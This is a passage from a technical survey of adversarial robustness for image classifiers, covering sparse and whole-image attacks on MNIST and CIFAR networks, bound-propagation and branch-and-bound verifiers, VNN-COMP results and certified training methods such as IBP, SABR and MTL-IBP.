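They ran many attacks on each classifier and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The attacks included PGD and similar methods, attacks computed on a substitute network, and several that use only the classifier's outputs. Because ABS has no convenient gradients for an attacker to use, they estimated gradients numerically and also designed an attack that moves the image step by step toward one that another class's generator would produce. Each pair in the table below gives the median size of the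 smallest successful change, then the accuracy under attack when the size of the change is capped at a fixed limit. L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L-infinity (limit 0.3) | L2 (limit 1.5) | L0 (limit 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 99.1% | 0.08; 0% | 1.1; 8% | 9; 19% |
| CNN with rounding | 98.5% | 0.34; 64% | 0.9; 3% | 11; 38% |
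| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 0.19; 22% | 1.5; 53% | 10; 34% |
| Madry's network | 98.8% | 0.34; 88% | 1.4; 35% | 4; 0% |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 0.44; 77% | 1.3; 39% | 36; 82% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23; 8% | 2.3; 80% | 22; 78% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the whole-image attack from 0% to 88%, but Madry's network, which was trained this way, was the weakest of the six when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount. Changing four of the 784 pixels was enough to make it misclassify half the test images, compared with nine for the ordinary CNN, and changing twelve was enough for all of them. It was also weaker than the ordinary CNN against random specks, which were placed without searching for good positions. The median number of changed pixels needed to cause an error was 13.5 for Madry's network and 44 for the ordinary CNN.

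Schott and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the L-infinity measure. The near-binary pixels of MNIST do not explain why Madry's network did worse than an untreated one, since the CNN with rounding did slightly better under L0 than the CNN without it. L-infinity training tends to make linear classifiers rely on fewer pixels. A similar effect in Madry's network would fit the result, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

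Neither version of ABS had the best result in every column. Rounding raised its accuracy under L-infinity and L0 attacks but halved it under L2 attacks. The ranking also depends on the fixed limits on perturbation size. Madry's network had the highest L-infinity accuracy at 0.3, the size it was trained on, but Schott and colleagues note that a limit of 0.35 would have strongly favoured ABS with rounding.

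### The generative model's own bounds

ABS also comes with a lower bound on its robustness, which Schott and colleagues derived from the way it compares images. Let $a$ be the L2 distance from an image to the nearest picture that the correct class's generator can draw, and $d$ the distance to the nearest picture from a rival generator. A change of L2 size δ can raise the first distance to at most $a + \delta$ and lower the second to no less than $d - \delta$. If the classifier compared only these distances, no change smaller than

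$$\frac{d - a}{2}$$

could alter its answer. The full formula adds terms for how typical each generated picture is of its class, and takes the smallest result over all the rivals.

The average bound over the MNIST test set was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for the version with rounding. Schott and colleagues compare these with 0.48, an earlier guarantee by Hein and Andriushchenko for a network of similar accuracy. An L2 change of 0.69 moves each pixel by about 0.025 if it is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, or by about 0.31 if it is concentrated on five. Changing a single pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1, so for a digit with the average bound, the formula doesn't guarantee robustness to even one such change. The 78% and 82% in the L0 column therefore depend entirely on attacks having failed.

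The bound also depends on the program's search finding the true nearest picture from each rival generator. If the search misses a closer one, $d$ is too large and so is the bound. Schott and colleagues consider the error small because the space they search is smooth and has few dimensions, but a sound certificate would need a proven lower limit on $d$.

### Limits on both the number of pixels and the size of each change

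Full-range changes are easy to see, so Croce and Hein also studied attackers who may change at most k pixels, each only slightly. If every pixel has the same limit ε, the reachable set is $R_k(x; \varepsilon)$. The attacks are easy to adapt. CornerSearch tries $x_i - \varepsilon$ and $x_i + \varepsilon$ for each pixel instead of black and white, and PGD₀ clips each change to ε before choosing which k to keep.

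A uniform limit still leaves visible specks on a plain background, as Croce and Hein show on MNIST with ε = 0.2. For their measurements they therefore used a limit that varies across the image,

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \kappa\, s_i, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\min(s_i^{\text{row}},\, s_i^{\text{col}})},$$

where $s_i^{\text{row}}$ is the standard deviation of the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and $s_i^{\text{col}}$ is the same for the neighbours above and below. A pixel that matches both neighbours in either direction cannot change at all, which freezes the background and the inside of thick strokes. At κ = 0.8, the value for MNIST, a pixel at a sharp corner can move by more than 0.5, so a guarantee at ε = 0.3 would not cover every such attack.

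Croce and Hein attacked five networks that differed in the image changes used to train them. The figures are the networks' accuracies on 500 digits under attack.

| Training | Pointwise, k = 15 | SparseFool, k = 15 | PGD₀, k = 15 | CornerSearch, k = 15 | Size-limited PGD, k = 50 | Size-limited CornerSearch, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% | 49.2% | 80.4% |
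| L-infinity (Madry) | 1.6% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| L2 | 73.0% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| Few pixels, full range | 55.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% | 57.8% | 73.8% |
| Few pixels, size-limited | 19.4% | 26.8% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 93.6% | 95.4% |

Madry's network had 88.2% accuracy when 50 pixels could change within the local limits, but 0.0% when 15 pixels could change without those limits. The size of the changes matters more here than their number, since L-infinity training protects well against sparse changes as long as they are fairly small. Training directly on size-limited sparse changes gave the best protection against them, and that network had the highest clean accuracy of the five, 99.29%. But it was little better than the ordinary network against full-range changes.

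Training on full-range changes to 20 pixels lowered clean accuracy to 96.38% and gave limited protection against few-pixel attacks. Accuracy was 74.6% under PGD₀, the attack that generated the training examples, but 39.8% under CornerSearch, so the network resisted PGD₀ much better than it resisted few-pixel changes in general. L2 training gave nearly as much protection, with 34.0% accuracy under the most successful attack, and had a clean accuracy of 98.95%.

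### Sparse attacks on colour photographs

On colour photographs, L-infinity training gives a little protection against sparse attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, ten-pixel CornerSearch attacks reduced accuracy to 10.8% on a network with L-infinity training and 2.2% on an ordinary one. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, used SparseFool to attack a CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 8/255. The attack still succeeded on every image, but the median share of the image it changed rose from 1.27% to 2.44%.

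*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) likewise finds that attacks on adversarially trained networks generally change more of the image, and interprets this as greater robustness to sparse changes. That interpretation is too strong as a general rule. The two attacks in that comparison limit L1 size or a close relative of it, and neither searches directly for the fewest pixels, so they can miss successful changes that use fewer. The MNIST results are also evidence against it, since the smallest successful changes to Madry's network used fewer pixels than those to an ordinary CNN.

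### Reported accuracies that stronger attacks lowered

Croce and Hein's results for Madry's network show how far an estimate of robustness can depend on the attack. On the same digits, with k = 15, the network's accuracy was 96.0% under SparseFool, 60.0% under PGD₀, 1.6% under the pointwise attack and 0.0% under CornerSearch. Each attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the 0.0% supersedes the other three figures. On the ordinary network, however, PGD₀ lowered accuracy more than CornerSearch did, so a careful evaluation runs several attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

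The same happened with L2 attacks. Madry and colleagues report a median L2 change above 5 for their MNIST network. Schott and colleagues found a median of 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted classes. Their gradient attacks on the same network reached medians no lower than 4.8, or 3.4 with numerically estimated gradients.

Schott and colleagues reported 78% accuracy for their own model, ABS, when twelve pixels may change (k = 12), measured mainly with the pointwise attack. Beliaev and colleagues later ran Sparse-RS on it with the same k and up to 10,000 queries per image, and accuracy fell to 45%. The model had not changed, so its true robust accuracy at this k is at most 45% and may be much lower. Schott and colleagues had warned that more effective attacks might exist and released the trained model so that others could look for them.

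A network's measured robustness depends on the number of queries an attack makes as well as on the attack's design. Beliaev and colleagues also tested a network with their trimmed sums in its first layer, after adversarial training with Sparse-RS. The attack could give a changed pixel almost any value, which makes it stronger than one restricted to the normal pixel range. With eight pixels changed, accuracy was 85.94% after 300 queries per image, 73.24% after 1,000 and 58.79% after 5,000. Accuracy was still falling at the largest budget, so 58.79% probably overstates the network's robustness too. An otherwise similar network without the trimming step had zero accuracy at k = 3, even after adversarial training.

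Fast attacks cause a related problem when researchers use them in training. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies CIFAR-10 networks trained against a one-step sparse attack, which is faster than the usual 20 steps. These networks are weak against sAA, a more thorough set of sparse attacks, with 20 changed pixels. The paper calls this catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

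## Proofs for a trained network when every pixel may change

When every attack on an image fails, only a verifier can determine whether the network is robust there. Most verifiers use *bound propagation*: they start from the range of each pixel and compute limits on the units of the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the margin. The methods differ in how well they account for different units depending on the same pixels. Those that do this better compute tighter limits but take longer.

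Each unit of a ReLU network computes $n$, a weighted sum of the values from the layer below plus a constant, and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(n) = \max(0, n)$. The margin against one rival class is a final weighted sum of such outputs.

A network with two pixels is enough to compare the methods. Suppose both pixels are at 0.5, ε is 0.1 and the margin is

$$M(x) = 0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

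The first unit is above zero when pixel 1 is brighter, and the second when pixel 2 is brighter. The margin is therefore 0.3 minus the absolute difference between the two pixels. An attacker minimizes it by moving the pixels as far apart as allowed, to (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), where the margin is 0.1. Because this is positive, the image is robust, and a perfect verifier would return a bound of 0.1.

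### Interval bounds

The cheapest method gives each quantity in the network a lowest and a highest possible value. If the values $v_i$ from the layer below lie between $p_i$ and $q_i$, the lowest possible value of the sum $c + \sum_i w_i v_i$ is

$$c + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i\, p_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i\, q_i,$$

and exchanging $p_i$ and $q_i$ gives the highest. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier can simply apply it to both ends of the range.

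In the example, each pixel lies in [0.4, 0.6], so each difference lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and each unit's output lies in [0, 0.2]. The lower bound on the margin is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the verifier cannot certify the image.

The bound is too low because it combines the worst values of two units, and no single image can produce both. The first unit reaches 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4), and the second only at (0.4, 0.6). *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this *dependency problem* with the expression $2x - x$. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so does the result, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and returns [−1, 2].

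In the two-pixel example, the interval bound for a given ε is 0.3 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε. Intervals therefore certify the image only for ε below 0.075, although it is robust for every ε below 0.15. The bounds get looser in deep networks, because each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the layer before. But computing them takes little more computation than running the network twice, and researchers can train networks for which interval bounds are good enough to certify robustness.

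### ReluVal and the falling share of proofs

ReluVal, a verifier built by Wang and colleagues, improves on plain intervals in two ways. The first is to keep each unit's value, where possible, as a formula in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers, so that repeated terms can cancel. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny steering network with two inputs, a distance between 4 and 6 and an angle between 1 and 5. The network's output must not exceed 20. Plain intervals put the output between 0 and 22, which is inconclusive. With formulas, the output simplifies to the distance plus twice the angle, which lies between 6 and 16, so the limit holds.

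This works because the inputs of both hidden units in that network are always positive. When a unit's input may take either sign, ReluVal replaces the formula with numeric bounds. Both units in the two-pixel example have such inputs, so the bound there is still −0.1.

ReluVal's second remedy is to split the set of inputs into smaller boxes and bound each one separately. Halving the range of pixel 1 raises the interval bound from −0.1 to 0, which still doesn't prove robustness. Halving pixel 2 as well gives four boxes, each with a bound of 0.1, which proves that the image is robust. Wang and colleagues show that the overestimate shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the boxes, so enough splitting gives any desired precision. To save work, ReluVal first splits the input that could change the output most, based on its range and on limits on the gradient.

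The number of boxes is the obstacle for images, because halving each of the 784 pixel ranges once would create $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$. Wang and colleagues designed ReluVal mainly for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs. On those networks, it ran on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier verifier based on a logic solver.

They also ran a preliminary test on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 units and a clean accuracy of 98.28%. Out of 1,000 random test images, ReluVal proved 956 safe for changes of size 1 and 721 for changes of size 2. These sizes must be in grey levels (about 0.004 and 0.008 on the scale from 0 to 1), because a change of 1 on that scale could turn any digit into any other.

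The paper is inconsistent about larger changes. According to its results section, the share of images proved safe drops quickly to 0 in tests of up to five grey levels, but according to its introduction, 39.4% of 5,000 images were proved safe at five grey levels. In both accounts, the share falls while the changes are still small. Five grey levels is an ε of about 0.02, whereas attacks on the ordinary convolutional network that Schott and colleagues tested needed a median change of 0.08. The comparison is rough because the two networks have different designs, but it suggests that many of the images without proofs are in fact robust. Wang and colleagues also report more timeouts as the changes grow.

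### Why a larger ε is harder to prove

Part of the decline is genuine, because a larger ε gives the attacker more images and the true minimum margin can only fall. The rest comes from the ReLU units. Suppose a unit's input lies between $p$ and $q$ for all permitted images. If $p$ is at least 0, the unit always outputs its input unchanged. If $q$ is at most 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases the unit is *stable*, and a verifier can treat it as a linear function without losing precision. If $p$ is negative and $q$ is positive, the unit is *unstable*, because some permitted images may switch it on and others off.

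For a unit in the first layer, the whole-image attack can move the input by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose the absolute values of a unit's weights add up to 10 and its input is 0.5 on the original digit. If each pixel can change by at most one grey level, the unit's input can move by about 0.04, so the unit stays on. At ε = 0.1, the input can move by 1 if every pixel has room to change, so the unit becomes unstable.

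A larger ε also widens the input ranges of units that were already unstable, which makes any simple description of their output less accurate. These errors build up through the layers because overly wide limits on one layer make the next layer's input ranges too wide as well. The verifier then has to treat some units as unstable even though no permitted image would switch them. A program that examines both settings of every unstable unit may need to check $2^{20}$ (about a million) cases for 20 such units and $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) for 40.

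### Linear relaxation of the ReLU units

Plotted against its input, an unstable unit's output is a bent line, flat up to zero and rising after it. *Linear relaxation* encloses it between two straight lines:

$$\alpha n \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(n) \;\le\; \frac{q\,(n - p)}{q - p}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent line, and any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. The verifier uses the upper line where a larger output would reduce the margin, and the lower line where a larger output would increase it.

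Two widely used methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, apply these lines from the margin backwards:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each output with its upper or lower line, according to the sign of its weight. The bound is now a linear function of that layer's inputs.
3. Write those inputs as weighted sums of the outputs of the layer below.
4. Repeat the replacement until only pixels remain.

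The result is a linear function that never exceeds the margin on any permitted image, $M(x') \ge c + \sum_i a_i x'_i$. Its minimum over the ε-box has an exact formula. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest permitted values of pixel $i$,

$$\min_{x'} \Big( c + \sum_i a_i x'_i \Big) = c + \sum_i \min(a_i l_i,\; a_i u_i).$$

If every pixel can move by ε in both directions, this equals $c + \sum_i a_i x_i - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$, as it would for a linear classifier. In effect, the verifier builds a linear classifier for this one digit and this one ε, with a margin that never exceeds the network's, and computes its worst case exactly. Drawing the lines requires $p$ and $q$ for every unit, so the verifier first does the same backward calculation for the units in the earlier layers.

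In the two-pixel example, $p = -0.2$ and $q = 0.2$ for both units, so the upper line is $0.5(n + 0.2)$. Adding the two lines gives

$$0.5(x_1 - x_2 + 0.2) + 0.5(x_2 - x_1 + 0.2) = 0.2.$$

The pixel terms cancel, so the margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the verifier certifies the image. This bound equals the true minimum. Unlike ReluVal's formulas, the lines still bound an unstable unit in terms of the pixels, so terms from different units can cancel.

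The method is not always exact, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the second unit's input is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ instead of $x_2 - x_1$. Its range is still [−0.2, 0.2]. The true minimum margin is still 0.1, because the two outputs add up to at most 0.2. If both units are on, their sum is $2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 0.2, and a single unit cannot exceed 0.2. But the two upper lines now add up to $x_1 - 0.3$, which reaches 0.3 when $x_1 = 0.6$. The margin bound is therefore 0, which is not enough for a certificate because the bound must be positive.

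| Method | Bound, original example | Bound, changed example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exact minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 |

α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, adjusts the free slopes α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound, as its developers explain in a contest report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. This would not help in the changed example, where both units lower the margin and the calculation uses only upper lines. The 0.1 is missing because a single straight line cannot follow the bend.

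### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

An exact method has to represent the bend itself. Mixed-integer programming does so with a variable $d$ for each unstable unit that can only be 0 or 1. If $z$ is the unit's output, the constraints are

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge n, \qquad z \le q\,d, \qquad z \le n - p\,(1 - d).$$

When $d = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $z = n$, so the unit is on. When $d = 0$, the first and third force $z = 0$, so the unit is off. The weighted sums between layers and the limits on the pixels are already linear, so a general-purpose solver can search for the lowest margin over all pixel values and all settings of the switches. In both versions of the two-pixel example, it would return 0.1.

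The formulation is closely related to linear relaxation. If the solver lets $d$ take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints limit $z$ to at most the upper line, $q(n-p)/(q-p)$. Solvers normally begin with this easier problem and then fix the switches one by one. Tight limits $p$ and $q$ bring the upper line closer to the bend and show that some units are stable and therefore need no switch.

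Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used this approach in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019) to find the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, which nobody had done before. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for the remaining 95.62%. However, the network had been trained in a way that made proofs easier, so an exact solver might not finish on an ordinary network at the same ε.

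An ε of 0.1 is more than twelve times the two grey levels at which ReluVal already could not prove robustness for over a quarter of its images. The networks were trained differently and the verifiers use different methods, so the two published figures alone are not enough to separate the effects of training and method.

### Branch and bound on the ReLU units

Branch and bound also reaches exact answers, but it uses the fast linear bounds at every step in place of a general-purpose solver. Applied to ReLU units, it proceeds as follows:

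1. Compute the linear bound on the margin for all permitted images. If it is positive, stop with a certificate.
2. Look for a permitted image that the network misclassifies. If there is one, stop with a counterexample.
3. Choose an unstable unit and divide the images into those for which its input is at least 0 and those for which it is at most 0. The unit is now linear in each part.
4. Compute a new bound for each part, discard the parts with a positive bound, and split the others again.

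The changed two-pixel example needs two splits. The first is on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. Where this difference is negative or zero, the first unit outputs 0, and the upper line for the second gives a margin of at least 0.1, which settles that part. Where the difference is positive or zero, the first unit outputs $x_1 - x_2$, and the bound becomes

$$0.7 - 1.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2,$$

whose minimum is 0 at (0.6, 0.4). This part needs a second split, on the sign of $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. With both units on, the margin is $1.3 - 2x_1$, and with only the first on it is $0.3 - x_1 + x_2$. Neither can fall below 0.1. The proof is complete after three final parts rather than the four that would come from trying every combination. On a large network, nearly all of the savings come from discarding parts early like this.

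A split also adds information that the simple box formula does not use. In a part where $n \ge 0$, the verifier may subtract $\beta n$ from its linear bound for any $\beta \ge 0$, because this can only lower the bound on images in that part. The minimum over the whole box is then still valid for the part, and the verifier can tune β to maximize it. β-CROWN uses this method to keep the fast box formula after many splits. α,β-CROWN, which combines β-CROWN with adjustable slopes, switches to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

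ReluVal's bisection is also branch and bound, but it splits inputs instead of units. Which works better depends on the problem. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks. Splitting units has a clear advantage for an MNIST digit, because a single split fixes the behaviour of one unit exactly, while halving the range of one of the 784 pixels usually changes very little.

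Complete verification takes exponential time in the worst case, even with branch and bound. One set of problems in Ladner and colleagues' contest illustrates this difficulty with 100 networks that encode random logical formulas of up to 100 true-or-false variables, so verifying a network amounts to solving its formula. Four verifiers settled all 100 problems. Their rules for choosing splits evidently avoid most of the possible combinations at this size.

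### What verifiers could settle in 2025 and 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on shared problems each year. A problem, or *instance*, consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and scores nothing for a timeout. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of instances. The 2026 contest had 13 verifiers and 30 sets.

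α,β-CROWN came first in 2026. Vibecheck came second, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best verifiers in both years ran linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had identical totals on each of the three 2026 sets that contain MNIST classifiers. The last column is for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs a projected gradient descent attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits.

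| Set | Networks | Instances | Top two: proved, refuted, open | SuperSimple: proved, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Seven layers of 250 units, for MNIST and two sets of colour photographs | 180 | 25, 127, 28 | 21, 126 |
| Relusplitter | Rewritten versions of older networks, some for MNIST | 120 | 96, 24, 0 | 28, 24 |
| Distribution shift | An MNIST classifier behind an image generator | 72 | 64, 8, 0 | 53, 8 |

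The CORA set is the closest to the ordinary whole-image problem. It covers three training methods, two of which aim at robustness, and allows an average of 30 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN needed about 0.3 seconds for most counterexamples and just over one second for most proofs, though the longer proofs took several seconds. SuperSimple, which runs an attack followed by one linear relaxation, settled all but five of the instances that the top two tools settled. Neither of the top two settled 28 of the instances in time.

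Ladner and colleagues combine the results for the nine CORA networks and do not give ε for each instance. The 28 open cases may therefore come from MNIST or from the colour photographs, and the totals do not show the ε at which proofs begin to fail. Tjeng and colleagues' result is more specific because it covers one network at one ε and gives an answer for every test image.

The Relusplitter set gives direct evidence about unstable units. Its designers take an existing network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. A simple identity shows how this is possible:

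$$z = c + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - z).$$

If $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, a single stable unit can represent it. With $c = 2$, the right-hand side has the same value but uses two unstable units. This makes the proof harder, although the network's outputs, its true robustness and ε do not change.

The set mixes original and rewritten networks, with three times the time limit for the rewritten ones. SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 provable instances, while the top two proved them all. On the CORA set, SuperSimple proved 21 instances and the top two proved 25. Splitting units therefore made a much bigger difference on the networks with added instability. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so some of its failures may be due to slow hardware rather than loose bounds.

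In the third set, which uses MNIST, a generator in front of the classifier shears the digit. The permitted inputs are a small range of generator settings, not changes to individual pixels. Seven verifiers proved 64 of these instances, and six of the seven also found all eight counterexamples. A proof here covers only images that this generator can produce, so it gives no certificate for L-infinity perturbations of the image, whatever their size.

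The shares of solved instances are also not certified accuracies, because the organisers and contributors select the instances. For a set based on CIFAR-100, which contains colour photographs in 100 classes, the contributors removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple then proved none of the 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN proved 127. SuperSimple would have done much better on a random sample of test images.

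A verifier with a low overall rank can still solve instances that higher-ranked ones cannot. On one CORA instance, Bright, which came seventh, found a proof in under five seconds, and none of the others did. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* reaches the same conclusion from a broader comparison. In the 2022 competition, for example, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances with fully connected networks that the other could not. A digit that one verifier leaves undecided may therefore be easy for another, as in Maleki and colleagues' experiment with two verifiers.

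The aircraft networks show how much faster verification has become. Some of the original checks of ACAS Xu properties took days, and others did not finish. In 2018 ReluVal needed about four hours to check the first property on all 45 networks. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds. The newer programs also had graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of the gain.

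Timeouts are still common on larger networks. For another set in the 2026 contest, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained for provability on colour photographs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The program timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 4.99%. The wider of two CIFAR-10 networks trained for ε = 2/255 had 1,433 timeouts, while its counterpart trained for 8/255 had only 132. The 8/255 network was easier to verify at its own ε, even though a larger ε makes any given network harder to verify. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 57.74% compared with 85.37% for the other.

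## Networks trained so that whole-image proofs succeed

A network's training largely determines whether a verifier can prove anything about it. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared training methods on a single seven-layer convolutional architecture. After adversarial training for ε = 0.1, their MNIST network was still 98.97% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. But MN-BaB, a complete branch-and-bound verifier, certified none of the first ten test images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. *Certified training* lowers a computed bound on the network's worst-case error, which makes certificates easier to find. When they trained the same architecture this way, using interval bounds, its certified accuracy was 98.26%.

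### From the loss at the image to the loss at the bounds

Classifiers usually learn by lowering the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(f_y - f_j)}\Big),$$

which falls as the correct class's lead over each rival grows. Robust training would ideally lower the largest loss anywhere in the reachable set, but computing that loss is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst image an attack has found, which may be too low. Certified training uses a loss that may be too high. It replaces each difference $f_y - f_j$ with the lowest value that the verifier's bounds allow. For plain intervals, that is the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of the rival. Writing $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the loss under attack and $L_{\text{ver}}$ for the loss at the bounds,

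$$L_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{x' \in R(x)} L(x') \;\le\; L_{\text{ver}}.$$

In the two-pixel network, the margin is 0.3 minus the difference between the pixels. At ε = 0.1, the margin is 0.3 on the original image and 0.1 on the worst permitted one, while the interval bound is −0.1. The corresponding losses rise from 0.554 to 0.644 to 0.744. Certified training changes the weights to lower the third loss, which is computed from the interval bound. If it halves the weights of both hidden units, each unit outputs at most 0.1 and the bound rises to 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is positive and so certifies the prediction. But the network then responds only half as strongly to a difference between the pixels, and it may need that difference to classify other images correctly.

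An untrained network has very wide bounds, so training at the full ε from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the standard recipe for interval bound propagation (IBP) training in 2018, raise ε slowly from 0 to its target. Meanwhile they shift the weight from the ordinary loss to the bound by lowering κ from 1 to 0 in

$$\kappa\, L(x) + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{ver}}.$$

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this recipe for MNIST with 200 passes through the training images. The first ten are ordinary, and ε rises over the next 50. Shi and colleagues had already cut the total to 70 in 2021 by choosing starting weights that keep the intervals growing at a constant rate from layer to layer and adding a penalty that steadies the early phase.

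Later work often dropped the gradual change in κ. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) argues that this was a mistake. In its automated searches over training settings for colour photographs, the gradual change was crucial to the best results of interval training.

### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

Training with intervals usually gives higher certified accuracy than training with linear relaxation, even though linear relaxation gives tighter bounds. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. COLT, a 2020 method that trains with a tighter relaxation, certified 85.7% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, even with an exact solver for the final proofs. Interval training had already reached 91.79%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxation, because COLT's network needed less than a twentieth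 of the computation per image. Tight relaxations take a lot of computation, so researchers often apply them to small networks.

One explanation is that gradient descent works best when a small change in the weights causes a small change in the loss, but with tighter relaxations it can cause a large one. For example, a common rule for linear relaxation gives an unstable unit's lower line a slope of 1 if the unit's range extends further above zero than below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. A tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump, whereas interval bounds have no such switches.

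The other explanation is that training with interval bounds produces weights for which those bounds are nearly exact. Mao and colleagues checked this by drawing 50 random images from each ε-box and counting the units that were on for some images and off for others. In networks with certified training, this count was very close to the number of units left unstable under interval bounds, so few units were wrongly marked unstable. At ε = 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable units as EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training. With so few units to split, a complete verifier finishes quickly.

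The paradox has exceptions. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and linear relaxation for the final scores. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, it certified 93.90% of images, slightly more than the 93.80% for intervals alone. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that the tightest of the relaxations they compared did best against L2 changes, and also against small L-infinity changes to colour photographs.

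### Training on a small box or on a mixture

Plain interval training constrains a network more than robustness requires, because it also penalises weights that widen the intervals without making the network less robust. It tends to switch units off, since a unit that always outputs 0 adds no width. Newer methods relax the constraint by training on a loss that can be lower than the true worst-case loss. A low value of this loss does not prove robustness, so a complete verifier has to check the finished network, and the certificates it produces are as sound as any others.

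SABR, by Müller and colleagues (2023), first runs an attack, then propagates a small box around the image it finds. The small box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and SABR shifts it if necessary to keep it inside the ε-box. SABR reduces to ordinary interval training at λ = 1 and to adversarial training at λ = 0. In the two-pixel example, an attack finds (0.6, 0.4). With λ = 0.5, the small box is centred on (0.55, 0.45), so pixel 1 lies in [0.5, 0.6] and pixel 2 in [0.4, 0.5]. Pixel 1 is never darker than pixel 2 in this box, so the second unit is always off. The interval bound is therefore 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is the true minimum, whereas the full box gave −0.1.

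MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues (2024), averages the two losses instead:

$$(1 - \omega)\, L_{\text{adv}} + \omega\, L_{\text{ver}}.$$

TAPS uses intervals for the network's earlier layers and an attack on the later ones, so that the intervals' overestimate and the attack's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced AD-CERT in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It keeps the interval term but changes the attack term. An adversarially trained network of the same design acts as a teacher, and the new network is trained to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. If the teacher gives a digit a 90% probability of being a 3 and a 10% probability of being an 8, the target for the margin between the new network's scores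 for 3 and 8 is log 9, or about 2.2. By contrast, the ordinary attack loss keeps rewarding larger margins. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother.

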